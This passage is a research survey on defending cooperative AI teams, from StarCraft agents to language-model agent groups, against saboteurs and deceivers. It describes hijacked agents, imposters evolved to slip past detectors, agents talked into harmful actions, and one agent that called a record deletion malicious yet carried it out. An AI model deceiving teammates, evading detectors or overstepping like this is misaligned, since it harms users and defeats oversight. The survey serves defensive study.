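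Lauffer and colleagues tested RPG in small payoff tables, several Overcooked kitchens, a simplified version of the card game Hanabi and a coin-collecting game called STORM. They compared it with self-play, CoMeDi and four adversarial methods without RPG. In the small kitchen, agents trained with adversarial diversity and RPG scored 240 with both their own partners and others. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass ingredients to the other, agents trained this way worked almost perfectly with any partner, while self-play agents often scored close to zero with partners trained with other methods.

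They also ran a fresh-adversary test in a version of STORM where the agents can't see each other. Both agents score when they meet and show coins of the same color. The table gives the defended agent's average reward against three kinds of newly trained adversary. A plain saboteur minimizes the agent's score by any means. The other two have to be rational. One minimizes the agent's score, and the other maximizes its regret, the gap between its score and what another agent achieves with the same adversary. The PAIRED method trains an agent to reduce this regret.

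| Training of the defended agent | Plain saboteur | Rational, lowest score | Rational, highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial training, no RPG | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with RPG | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| PAIRED with RPG | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial diversity with RPG | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |

Training with a rational adversary protected agents well against new rational adversaries. Training for diversity barely helped against regret-maximizing adversaries, even though it had produced agents that worked well with unfamiliar partners in the kitchen game. The comparison is loose because the games differ, but it suggests that cooperating with varied partners and resisting an adversary are separate skills.

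There is no proof that RPG converges to truly rational adversaries. Adding it to adversarial diversity also made training take about three times as long.

### Is the malicious teammate missing from training?

The rationality condition keeps real saboteurs out of training. The zero scores against the plain saboteur are weak evidence that this exclusion matters, because in STORM both agents get nothing if either collects no coins. No training method could have done better, even one that included saboteurs.

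The exclusion matters when the agent has a way to protect itself. Suppose the agent in the throwing game can also score 0.5 by carrying the tool itself. An agent trained only with rational partners always throws, so it scores 0 with a saboteur instead of 0.5. An agent trained only with a saboteur always carries, so it scores 0.5 with an honest partner instead of 2. To do well with both kinds of partner, an agent has to train with both and learn to tell them apart.

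*ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support. One of the methods it tested trains partners to minimize the team's score. Agents trained with these partners did better than all others in a kitchen where each cook can reach everything needed to work alone. In two tasks where agents have to coordinate to score at all, the method came last among the existing ones. The hostile partners had apparently taught agents to rely on themselves, which helps only when a task can be done alone. All the partners in the final test were cooperative, so the experiment doesn't show how well these agents would have coped with a saboteur.

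ROTATE generates teammates that maximize the agent's regret, which is the gap between its score and the best score anyone could achieve with that teammate. A teammate that ruins the task for every partner doesn't increase regret, because even its best partner does badly. But a teammate can still cause high regret by cooperating with its ideal partner and becoming useless as soon as anyone else does something unexpected. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that cooks well but stops for good if its partner comes too close. Their objective therefore also rewards teammates for remaining useful to some partner in the situations that arise during training, including those the agent gets into.

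One test used a five-round game with an action that costs the team a point and ends the game. Teammates trained on regret alone chose this action almost every time in over a third of the possible situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never chose it.

This requirement is weaker than the one Lauffer and colleagues set, in that the teammate only has to be competent, not ideal for some partner. But the teammate also has to stay competent in situations that its ideal partner would never reach, which makes the requirement stronger in that respect. This added demand is a drawback for defense against deception. A teammate that cooperates under some conditions and turns destructive under others is much like a hidden saboteur, and ROTATE is designed to keep such teammates out of training. Wang and colleagues justify this by stating that the teammates an agent will eventually meet are "assumed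 to act in good faith".

### Results with unfamiliar partners

Better training partners clearly help an agent work with cooperative strangers. Wang and colleagues tested agents in a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens, with 9 to 13 unseen teammates for each task, some hand-written and others trained with reinforcement learning. Agents trained with ROTATE had the highest average score on five of the six tasks.

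Making training partners more cooperative didn't always help. In one kitchen, agents did best with new teammates when ROTATE put a moderate weight on competence, while in the foraging game, increasing the weight kept helping. Rahman, Cui and Stone similarly point out in *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* that optimizing earlier measures of variety doesn't always produce the most robust agent.

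The mix of training partners also affects how well an agent works with new ones. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) gave every method the same ten training partners for a cooking game. Their method makes the agent practice more with the team compositions in which it does worst. They then tested the agents with partners they had not met in training, using scenarios from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games. Their agent averaged 274 points, compared with 172 for an agent that practiced equally with every combination and 101 for one trained by self-play.

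They also ran a seed swap, testing the agent with a second group of ten partners made by the same procedure. The agent's worst score fell from 225 with its training partners to 66 with the new ones. Its largest shortfall from the best achievable score was about 266 in both groups, so some of the new partners may just have been harder to score with.

The original Melting Pot paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), states that to do well on its tests, agents should already have explored during self-play behavior similar to that of the test partners. A deceiver using a new strategy would fall outside the behavior they had explored.

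A high score on such tests may not even reflect skill at cooperation. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams submitted agents for 51 unseen scenarios. The winning entry used rules written for those games. The top entries tended to do best in scenarios that required no special cooperative ability, and some lower-ranked entries were better at following conventions and returning favors.

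### Results with hostile partners

Far fewer experiments include partners that work against the agent. Villin and colleagues included some in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 4 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. One of the nine training partners always defects. This partner is selfish rather than malicious, since defecting increases its own payoff, but it exploits trust.

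An agent trained equally with all nine training partners learned roughly to cooperate until its partner defected. Against the constant defector, that strategy loses the first round and scores 2. The agent trained for the worst case mostly defected and scored 3, the maximum against that partner. However, it had trained so little with cooperators that it had no sensible response to cooperation. It averaged 7.69 over the training partners, compared with 8.54 for the first agent.

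*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar test of language-model agents, a 2024 contest in which they negotiated, organized strikes and formed alliances in ordinary language. Some of the unseen test scenarios included partners chosen to be uncooperative. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required agents to discourage antisocial behavior, persuade others or negotiate.

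Several contestants said their agents had done much better in the practice scenarios, which suggests they had tailored the agents too closely to those scenarios. Every entry used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the scores are a poor guide to what today's much stronger models can do. The contest also doesn't isolate deception, because a partner can be openly uncooperative.

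Studies of teams trained against saboteurs give more direct evidence, but the teams' designers usually control all the loyal members, which isn't possible in ad hoc teamwork.

Villin and colleagues do prove a guarantee for unseen partners, provided that each is close to one from training. If every new partner is within a distance $\epsilon$ of a training partner, the agent's worst score falls by less than

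$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon\, T^2 R$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $R$ the largest reward per round. In their prisoner's dilemma, $\epsilon = 0.5$, $T = 3$ and $R = 5$, so the bound allows a loss of 11.25 from a worst score of 3. Scores can't go below 0, so the guarantee is empty there. In practice, the agent's worst score with 512 slightly altered partners was still 3.

The guarantee is even less useful against a deceiver. It measures the distance between two partners by the situation in which they behave most differently. A saboteur that copies a familiar teammate except at one decisive moment can therefore be at the maximum distance from that teammate, even though the agent sees no difference until that moment.

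## Can a team of trained agents withstand a saboteur whose aim it does not know?

Training can make a team much harder to sabotage, even for an adversary the team hasn't faced before. In one set of StarCraft II battles, a defended team won 52% to 72% of the time against three unfamiliar saboteurs, while an undefended team won 0% to 38%. But a fourth saboteur, which had trained against a different team, cut the defended team's win rate to 38%. A saboteur trained against the defended team itself might do even more damage.

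The loyal agents in these teams all train together, but they don't know which teammate an adversary controls or what the adversary's aim is.

### One hijacked agent is enough

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) studied a StarCraft II battle called 2s3z. Two Stalkers and three Zealots, each controlled by a separate agent, fight an enemy force with the same units. The trained team won about 99% of battles.

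The researchers then took over one Stalker and trained it with reinforcement learning to minimize the team's reward, while the other four agents kept their original policies. The average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and the team lost all 500 test games. That Stalker left its team at once and hid until the others were almost dead, then walked toward the enemy. At times it lured teammates away with it.

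A Stalker that chose its actions at random was enough to cause most of this damage. It brought the win rate down to 3.4%, so the team had never learned to manage without one of its members.

Lin and colleagues also reduced the win rate to zero without controlling the Stalker directly. They used the hostile policy to pick a harmful action, then made small changes to the Stalker's observations until its own policy chose that action. Checking an agent's policy before deployment would not catch this kind of saboteur, because the policy never changes.

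One suggested defense is for agents to estimate what their teammates are trying to achieve and so identify malicious ones. Another is to treat every teammate as a potential adversary during training. Later methods combine the two.

### Keeping a running belief about each teammate

In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) give each agent a *belief*, a set of probabilities about which teammates are compromised. The agent's policy takes this belief as an input, so the agent can cooperate with teammates that are probably not compromised and be careful around the others.

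Suppose an agent has three teammates, at most one of which is compromised. It starts out giving each a 10% chance of being the saboteur, which leaves a 70% chance that there is none. Teammate A then retreats in the middle of an attack. In this situation, a loyal teammate would retreat 10% of the time and a saboteur 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{A is compromised} \mid \text{A retreats}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.4$$

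The probability for each of the other two teammates falls to about 7%. If A retreats again under the same conditions, the probability for A rises to 80%.

The weak point is the 60%, which comes from a model of how saboteurs behave. Suppose a new saboteur does damage with a different action, one that loyal teammates take 10% of the time and the modeled saboteur only 5%. When A takes this action, the estimated probability that A is compromised drops from 10% to about 5%, so the sabotage makes A look more trustworthy.

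Agents can't apply Bayes' rule once deployed, because they don't know each other's policies. Li and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate how likely each teammate is to be compromised, based on what an agent has observed. During training, the designers know which agent is compromised and can correct the network. Its estimates still depend on the saboteurs it has trained with.

They prove that a policy that uses beliefs eventually does at least as well against a worst-case adversary as one that does not use them. The proof requires the beliefs to converge to the truth as the number of steps goes to infinity. A battle may end before that happens, especially if the saboteur behaves normally at first.

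In a fresh-adversary test, they froze the finished team and trained a new adversary to control each member in turn. The team's reward stayed close to the maximum and roughly matched that of a team told which member was compromised. However, their StarCraft battle was forgiving. It had four allied marines against three enemies, so losing one marine left an even fight.

A version of the team without beliefs made a mistake that looks like the result of deception. The saboteur advanced, and two teammates at half health retreated as if a healthy ally had come to relieve them. This left a weaker teammate exposed, and the enemy killed it immediately. The saboteur had only learned to minimize the team's reward and had not been trained to mislead anyone.

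### Sorting saboteurs by how much damage they do

Li and colleagues train their team against a single worst-case adversary. Kazari and Dán want to prepare a team for saboteurs with other aims too, and they point out that the search for a worst case often gets stuck on an adversary that isn't the worst. Their method, BATPAL (Bayesian Type-Partitioned Adversarial Learning), trains a team against several adversaries that do different amounts of damage.

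BATPAL uses the severity scale introduced earlier, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a saboteur hurts a reference team that has learned only to cooperate. With $K$ levels, level $k$ contains every saboteur with a severity above $(k-1)/K$ and up to $k/K$. Training works as follows:

1. Train the reference team without an adversary. Estimate its normal return, $V_{\max}$, and its return under the most damaging sabotage, $V_{\min}$.
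2. Create one adversary for each severity level.
3. In each round, randomly pick a level and a team member for that adversary to control, or leave the team without a saboteur.
4. Let the adversary play with the current team and, separately, with the reference team.
5. Update the adversary to do more damage to the current team while keeping its damage to the reference team within its level.
6. Update the current team, along with a network that estimates who is compromised and how severe the attack is.

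If $V(\pi, \rho)$ is the expected return of team $\pi$ with saboteur $\rho$, and $\pi_0$ is the reference team, the adversary in step 5 solves

$$\min_{\rho} V(\pi, \rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad l \le V(\pi_0, \rho) \le h$$

where $l$ and $h$ are the returns at the edges of its level. An adversary at a mild level can't use the most destructive tactics, so it has to find others, and the team gets practice against those too.

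Kazari and Dán prove that saboteurs of different severity must behave differently, but the guaranteed difference is tiny. They measure the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when two policies choose actions with the same probabilities. With rewards of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, two saboteurs whose effects on the reference team differ by 5 points must have an average divergence of at least 0.00125. If the difference were that small, an observer would need thousands of steps to tell them apart.

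A bigger limitation for deception is that severity measures how much damage a saboteur does, not how the saboteur does it. Two saboteurs that use entirely different tricks can have the same severity level, and BATPAL trains only one adversary per level.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Kazari and Dán also prove a limit on a team's regret, its shortfall from the best possible return. For a saboteur at level $k$, a team using the max-min policy for that level has

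$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{k}{K}\,(V_{\max} - V_{\min})$$

If $V_{\max} - V_{\min}$ is 20 and there are four levels, the bounds are 5, 10, 15 and 20. With a single level, the bound is 20 for every saboteur. Using four levels therefore improves the bound most for mild saboteurs and not at all at the most severe level.

The regret bound holds because the max-min policy for level $k$ has a worst case at least as good as the reference team's. By the definition of the levels, the reference team scores at least $V_{\max} - \frac{k}{K}(V_{\max} - V_{\min})$ with any saboteur at level $k$. No team can score more than $V_{\max}$, so the max-min policy's regret is at most $\frac{k}{K}(V_{\max} - V_{\min})$.

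The undefended reference team therefore already satisfies the bound. The result shows that BATPAL's approach can avoid the excessive caution of a single max-min policy, but not that it is safer than having no defense. The proof also assumes that agents can see the full state of the game and that the team is using the right policy for the victim and the severity level. A real team has to infer both. The case for BATPAL therefore depends on its experiments.

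### Results against unfamiliar saboteurs

Kazari and Dán trained a 2s3z team with four severity levels, then tested it with three saboteurs that none of the compared teams had encountered. ACT minimizes the team's reward. DYN-1 and DYN-2 balance damage against the risk of detection, and DYN-2 puts more weight on behaving normally.

The table gives the share of battles won. The belief method comes from Li and colleagues. The "limited attacker" defense comes from Liu and colleagues and the "population" defense from Vinitsky and colleagues, both adapted to teams. The last column is for a team that trained against the saboteur it faced and knew which one it was facing, which gives a rough upper limit. The fourth saboteur had trained against the belief method's team.

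| Saboteur | BATPAL | Belief method | Limited attacker | Population | No defense | Known saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| DYN-1 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| DYN-2 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Trained against the belief method | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

BATPAL beat the belief method in all four rows. The older population method did slightly better than BATPAL against DYN-2, but with 50 games for each of the five possible victims, the 0.03 difference could easily be chance. BATPAL's team also won 98% of battles without a saboteur, so it avoided the losses that come from never trusting anyone.

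BATPAL came within 0.03 of the upper limit against ACT, an openly destructive saboteur, but fell short by 0.31 against DYN-1 and 0.19 against DYN-2, which tried to look normal. The pattern was similar against the adversaries from its own training. At the most severe level, BATPAL had a win rate of 0.70, compared with 0.73 for a team that knew the saboteur. At the mildest level, the figures were 0.66 and 0.96. The bound allows the least regret for mild saboteurs, but the gap in win rates was much larger for them, probably because the team had trouble recognizing them.

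The advantage also varied between battles. In MMM, a battle with ten allied units, BATPAL won between 82% and 92% of the time against the three unfamiliar saboteurs, and even the undefended team won over 40% of the time. When ACT controlled three of the ten units, none of the tested defenses ever won. In a battle with eleven marines, BATPAL won only 29% of the time against the saboteur trained on the belief method's team. The population method won 49% of the time, although it hadn't trained with that saboteur either.

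### Which team did the saboteurs practice on?

Kazari and Dán trained ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2 against teammates with fixed policies, but they don't say in the main text or appendix which team supplied those policies. This was a fresh-adversary test if the policies came from the finished BATPAL team, but only a held-out test if they came from an ordinary cooperative team.

The win rates suggest that ACT trained against an ordinary team, not BATPAL's. ACT's only goal is to do damage, while DYN-1 also has to look normal, so if ACT had trained well against BATPAL's team, it should have hurt that team at least as much as DYN-1 did. Yet BATPAL's win rate was 0.72 against ACT and only 0.52 against DYN-1. Against the undefended team, the saboteurs rank as expected, with ACT doing the most damage and DYN-2 the least. However, ACT may have trained against BATPAL's team and got stuck during training.

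In either case, this team can do worse than 0.72. The saboteur that had practiced on the belief method's team reduced BATPAL's win rate to 0.38, and one that trained successfully against BATPAL's own team would do at least as much damage. The experiment therefore supports the claim that BATPAL helps with unfamiliar saboteurs, but it doesn't show that the team could withstand a saboteur that has a copy of it to practice on.

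The test also covers only a narrow range of unknown aims. All these saboteurs aimed to reduce the team's reward, and they differed mainly in how much weight they gave to looking normal. None pursued a separate goal that damaged the team only as a side effect, although such cases partly motivated Kazari and Dán's work.

### Why variety alone wasn't enough

To find out which parts of BATPAL matter, Kazari and Dán trained another 2s3z team against four fixed adversaries. Each balanced damage and stealth differently, and all four came from the same general method as DYN-1. The team still won only 14% of battles against DYN-1, compared with 52% for BATPAL.

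Kazari and Dán conclude that variety is necessary but not sufficient. But the comparison changes two things, because BATPAL's adversaries are sorted by severity and keep adapting to the team. A team can learn a fixed adversary's behavior, as Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner did, so adaptation could explain much of the difference. The gap against DYN-1 was also much smaller in a simple movement game with three agents, at 0.59 to 0.67 of the normalized reward.

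In 2s3z, removing beliefs cut BATPAL's win rate against ACT from 0.72 to 0.33. Surprisingly, a version given the true victim and severity level instead of an estimate did no better, at 0.34. Kazari and Dán attribute this to the level describing how severe an attack is but not what the attacker is doing. A team that trains with uncertain estimates may also learn to hedge, which would help when a new saboteur doesn't fit any level well.

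The number of levels mattered even more. BATPAL's win rate against ACT was 0.16 with three levels, 0.72 with four and 0.79 with five. In MMM, the same changes made almost no difference. Designers can choose a good number of levels if they have a suitable adversary to test against, but they won't have one for a saboteur nobody has thought of.

### Defending against a few hijacked moves

Other researchers study attackers that override a limited number of actions, often by different agents, rather than controlling one agent for the whole game. *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROMANCE, which evolves a population of such attackers. It selects them for the damage they do and the variety of their behavior, and alternates between improving the attackers and improving the team.

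Each of these attackers targets one agent at a time, so the others can learn to come to its aid. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turn this response into a weakness:

1. A model predicts when an attack would do the most damage over the next few steps.
2. At such a moment, the attacker overrides the action of one randomly chosen agent.
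3. It estimates which teammates would change their behavior most in response.
4. It overrides those teammates' actions for the next three steps, so they can't help.

Lee and colleagues also trained a team to resist this attack, using a method called WALL. The table shows average win rates over six StarCraft battles. All attackers came from random seeds not used in training. Each team faced the attack it had trained against and the other attack, which it had not trained against.

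| Team's training | No attack | ROMANCE's attackers | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 98.7% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Population (Vinitsky and colleagues) | 94.7% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

ROMANCE trained its team against varied but simple attacks, and the team lost much of its protection when a coordinated attacker started targeting the helpers. In a battle with eight marines, its win rate dropped from 90.9% to 28.6%. WALL's team, which trained against coordinated attacks, did better against ROMANCE's simpler attackers than ROMANCE's own team did.

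WALL in turn did badly against the attack Lee and colleagues published in 2026. IBAL, a defense that trains on this newer attack, randomly divides the team into two groups at the start of each game. It blanks out what each group can see of the other, and sometimes replaces one group's actions with those that reveal the least about what the other group is doing. IBAL makes these attacks more frequent as training succeeds.

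IBAL's team also learned to cope with missing teammates, a problem it hadn't trained on directly. After training with observations blanked out, it won 88.4% of battles with one of eight marines disabled. Training with the same observations distorted instead gave win rates of 78.1% for random noise and 38.5% for deliberately misleading changes. Learning to work without information from teammates seems to have prepared the team for losing one. But a missing teammate doesn't mislead anyone, so this is evidence that the team is self-reliant rather than that it can resist deception.

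A team that can resist a few hijacked moves may still do badly against a permanent saboteur. In 2s3z, ROMANCE's team won 62.4% of battles under the Wolfpack attack. Kazari and Dán ran a ROMANCE team in the same battle with a saboteur that controlled one agent throughout, and the team won 5% to 7% against ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2. Kazari and Dán call the comparison unfair because ROMANCE was built for attackers with a limited budget. The result is still informative about generalization, because the team had trained against varied attackers and had almost no protection against one that never stopped.

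### Does robustness to one problem predict robustness to another?

In the largest study of the question, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks, which went well beyond StarCraft to include robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. They trained cooperative teams with many different settings, then exposed them to 13 kinds of disturbance to observations, actions or the environment. Some disturbances affected every agent slightly, while others affected one agent more strongly.

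The paper found that teams that coped well with disturbed actions did not reliably cope well with disturbed observations or a changed environment. Robustness to a small disturbance of every agent was also a poor predictor of robustness to a severe disturbance of a single agent.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence on defenses. Most of these teams had no adversarial training, so although the correlations show that one kind of robustness doesn't predict another, they leave open whether training against one kind of attack helps with another. The attacks on actions were also mild. Even when they targeted a single agent, the attacker had only 20% of the control over that agent's choices.

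Published accounts conflict on whether the belief method protects teams against a kind of attack absent from training. In 2023, Li and colleagues reported that it protected teams from corrupted observations even though training had included only hostile actions. They reasoned that a false observation can hurt the team only by changing what the deceived agent does. But a 2025 paper with the same lead author cites the method as a defense that handles hostile actions and remains vulnerable to corrupted observations.

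The earlier argument is sound if only one agent receives false observations and the team is safe whatever that agent does. But a trained team is only approximately safe, and the argument fails when several agents are misled at once.

Ordinary training choices also had a large effect on robustness. Choosing the best settings for each task raised it by an average of 35% without any adversarial training. The same settings raised the robustness of ERNIE, an existing defense, by 66%. If a new defense beats older ones by a similar margin, part of its lead may therefore come from better tuning.

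The teams that cooperated best also tended to be the most robust under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. A high score in normal conditions is therefore a poor predictor of how well a team would cope with a determined saboteur.

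## Can groups of language-model agents catch a deceiver that changes tactics?

Groups of language-model agents can catch some deceivers that change tactics. In Le Mercier and colleagues' chess experiments, a separate detector trained on earlier imposters recognized new ones often enough for the team to play as well as it would have without one. But the detector did very badly on many of the newest strategies, even though nobody had tuned the new imposters against it. Asking the agents to watch each other also helped, but it made them less effective when everyone was honest.

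Unlike the StarCraft teams, these agents cooperate by writing to each other, so a saboteur can argue, invent evidence and blame others.

### The damage from one deceptive agent

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, planted a deceptive model in a *mixture of agents*. In this setup, three language models answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final model, the aggregator, combines the improved answers into one response.

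The first test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 questions on which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The aggregator, Llama 3.1 70B, won 38.1% of comparisons on its own and 49.2% with six honest helpers. When one helper argued for wrong conclusions and made up evidence, the win rate fell to 37.9%, slightly below the aggregator's score alone.

A deceiver did more damage when the agents depended on each other for information. In a test with 500 hard reading-comprehension questions, the aggregator couldn't see the passage and each helper saw only an excerpt. Accuracy was 92.8% with honest helpers and 44.3% with one deceiver, not much better than the 37.9% the aggregator scored with no help. In a version where every helper could read the whole passage, a deceiver lowered accuracy only from 97.4% to 87.8%, though that test used a different aggregator.

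A deceiver can also get honest agents to do harm for it. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (Nöther, Singla and Radanović, 2025) introduces BAD-ACTS, a benchmark with four simulated teams that plan trips, write financial articles, produce software or debate questions. One hijacked agent keeps doing its job while it tries to talk a teammate into one of 188 harmful actions, such as making an unauthorized purchase or writing malware. Each team member takes a turn as the adversary.

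Across seven models, the overall attack success rate ranged from 24.6% for Qwen3 to 44.7% for Llama 3.1 70B. It was 41.5% for GPT-4.1 and 32.8% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Nöther and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable. But the adversary always used the same model as its teammates, so larger models also faced more capable manipulators. Wolf and colleagues found that turning a helper deceptive lowered performance by 7.0 percentage points when the helper was a small Llama model and by 11.3 when it was the largest one.

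In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with 300 attacks on simulated four-agent teams in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Three of the six attack types come from outside the team, such as malicious text in the user's request, and the other three involve disloyal agents. A single agent that openly produced wrong or nonsensical output succeeded in 20% to 70% of attempts, depending on the model and how the team was organized. Agents that secretly worked together succeeded in at most 16% of attempts in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and team structure. That figure understates the danger of collusion, because an attempt could count as a failure when only one of the colluders completed its harmful task.

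Some agents noticed that something was wrong but went ahead anyway. One agent described a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious, then deleted them.

The deceivers in these three studies follow fixed instructions. The results show how vulnerable an ordinary team is, but not whether a defense would still work if the deceiver changed tactics.

### Removing the odd answer out

One defense avoids learning what deception looks like. Wolf and colleagues use the fact that a lone deceiver usually disagrees with everyone else:

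1. Convert each of the last three helpers' answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Sort the answers into two clusters by similarity.
3. Discard the smaller cluster and give the rest to the aggregator.

This raised accuracy on the reading test from 44% to 82%. On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 37.9% to 50.2%, about the same as with honest helpers. When the researchers kept every answer and told the aggregator which cluster each belonged to, accuracy on the reading test was only 55%.

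The method needs no examples of deception, so it has none that could become outdated. But it relies on honest agents agreeing and the deceiver standing out. Sorting three answers into two clusters always leaves one answer alone, so the method drops one even when no agent is lying. A deceiver that agreed with the others on most points but changed one important detail might end up in the larger cluster. Wolf and colleagues didn't test a deceiver that tried to avoid the filter.

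Nöther and colleagues tested a *guardian*, an extra agent that reads the team's messages and stops the task if it thinks an agent is acting maliciously. It reduced the attack success rate by 24% to 59%, depending on the model; for GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 41.5% to about 31%. The guardian also stopped roughly 5% of harmless tasks. The hijacked agent had the same instructions with and without the guardian, so this experiment also provides little evidence about an adversary that knows a guardian is watching.

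### What a general warning does

Le Mercier and colleagues generated their chess imposters with an automated search that varied the imposters' tone and style of argument. The search favored versions that did more damage or escaped detectors trained on earlier imposters, and it produced 240 strategies over four generations.

The researchers tested each type of team in 20 games. All the teams started from the same 20 openings, and each made up to 20 moves of its own.

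The three honest agents usually voted the same way. Over 4,644 turns with an imposter, all three rejected its move 69% of the time, all three voted for it 25% of the time, and they split 6% of the time. The agents were copies of the same model, and an argument that fooled one usually fooled the others. A team of different models might have been harder to fool all at once.

The table gives the median final advantage in centipawns. The early imposters come from the first two generations and the evolved ones from the last two. A dash means the researchers didn't run that combination.

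| Defense | No imposter | Early imposter | Evolved imposter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +198 | −116 | −284.5 |
| General warning | +46.5 | +72 | +145 |
| Detector's report shown to agents | +93 | – | +30.5 |
| Warning and report | +33 | – | +31.5 |
| Detector silently removes suspects | – | – | +262 |

The warning was only that one of the agents might be an imposter. It helped a lot against evolved imposters, even though it didn't describe their tactics. It also cut the honest team's advantage by about three quarters. Le Mercier and colleagues found that agents treated a possible imposter as a certain one. When there was no imposter, they accused honest teammates and sometimes themselves.

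Whether a warning is worthwhile therefore depends on how common imposters are. The mean scores allow a rough calculation. Without a warning, the team averaged 270.7 when everyone was honest and −58.9 with an evolved imposter. With a warning, it averaged 159.2 and 246.3. If a share $p$ of games contains an evolved imposter, the warning pays when

$$159.2(1-p) + 246.3p > 270.7(1-p) - 58.9p, \qquad \text{that is, when } p > 0.27$$

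The real threshold could be quite different, because the comparison exaggerates the warning's effect. In the warned games, the rules always gave the imposter one of the better moves to analyze and criticize. In the unwarned games, it could get a bad move and have to praise it, which never worked, according to the paper. The imposter also had a different number of chances to push a weak move in each kind of game. The team adopted 19.7% of the weak moves an evolved imposter pushed without a warning and 17.5% with one. Over nearly the same number of turns, that is about 67 weak moves without a warning and 54 with one, a small difference for a swing of more than four pawns.

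Chance probably had a large effect as well, because a few moves can decide a chess game and 20 games is a small sample. The warned team finished further ahead with an evolved imposter than with no imposter, although it chose the best available move 66.9% of the time in both cases. The researchers suggest that suspicion does less harm when there is a real imposter, which may partly explain the difference.

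The warning's effect on computation is clearer, since warned agents generated 57% more reasoning text per turn. The researchers' test for a difference between teams combines the final score, move quality and the amount of reasoning before each vote. The warned honest team differed from the unwarned one mainly in how much it reasoned, and its moves were about as good.

### Detectors that learn from old imposters

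A detector outside the team avoids this paranoia, but it must recognize deception from the messages. Le Mercier and colleagues score detectors by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of alarms that are correct) and *recall* (the share of imposters caught).

The table compares detectors on strategies that were not in their training data. In the middle column, each detector was trained on other strategies from the same four generations. In the last column, each was trained on the first two generations and tested on the last two.

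| Detector | Same generations | Later generations |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Pairs of neighboring words | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| General-purpose text representation | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned model, 1.2 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned model, 3 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Meta-trained model, 3 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.62 |

The word-pair detector had the highest score on new strategies from familiar generations, but its score fell by more than half on strategies from later generations. The score of 0.02 mentioned at the start comes from a narrower test, in which the detector was trained on the second generation and tested on the fourth, with only one message from each agent.

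Imposters that hid their telltale wording wrote longer messages, which grew from an average of 121 words in the second generation to 138 in the fourth, while honest messages stayed near 110. In one analysis, length alone identified late imposters better than word pairs did, although it did poorly in the main comparison.

The larger models' average of about 0.6 combines very high scores on some new strategies with very low scores on others. The meta-trained detector scored above 0.9 on 20 of the 22 third-generation strategies, which came from one further round of search. On 17 of the 40 fourth-generation strategies, from the next round, it scored below 0.2, missing most of the imposters' messages.

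### Learning a new tactic from 20 examples

If a detector is going to fail on new tactics, it could at least learn them quickly. *Meta-learning* trains a model to be easy to retrain. Le Mercier and colleagues applied a version called ANIL ("almost no inner loop") to a small language model. The model turns the agents' messages into a list of numbers called features, and a small network on top, the *head*, uses these to estimate the probability that a given agent is the imposter. Each round of training works as follows:

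1. Pick four known imposter strategies and treat each as if it were new.
2. For each strategy, take ten examples from imposters and ten from honest agents. Use them to make one small correction to the head, leaving the language model unchanged.
3. Test the corrected head on other examples of the same strategy.
4. Adjust the language model and the original head so that the corrected heads would have done better in step 3.

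Let $\phi$ stand for the language model's trainable parameters and $w$ for the head's. For strategy $i$, let $S_i$ be the 20 examples from step 2 and $Q_i$ the test examples from step 3. If $L$ measures the detector's errors, the correction and the training goal are

$$w_i = w - \alpha \nabla_w L(w, \phi; S_i), \qquad \min_{w,\phi} \sum_i L(w_i, \phi; Q_i)$$

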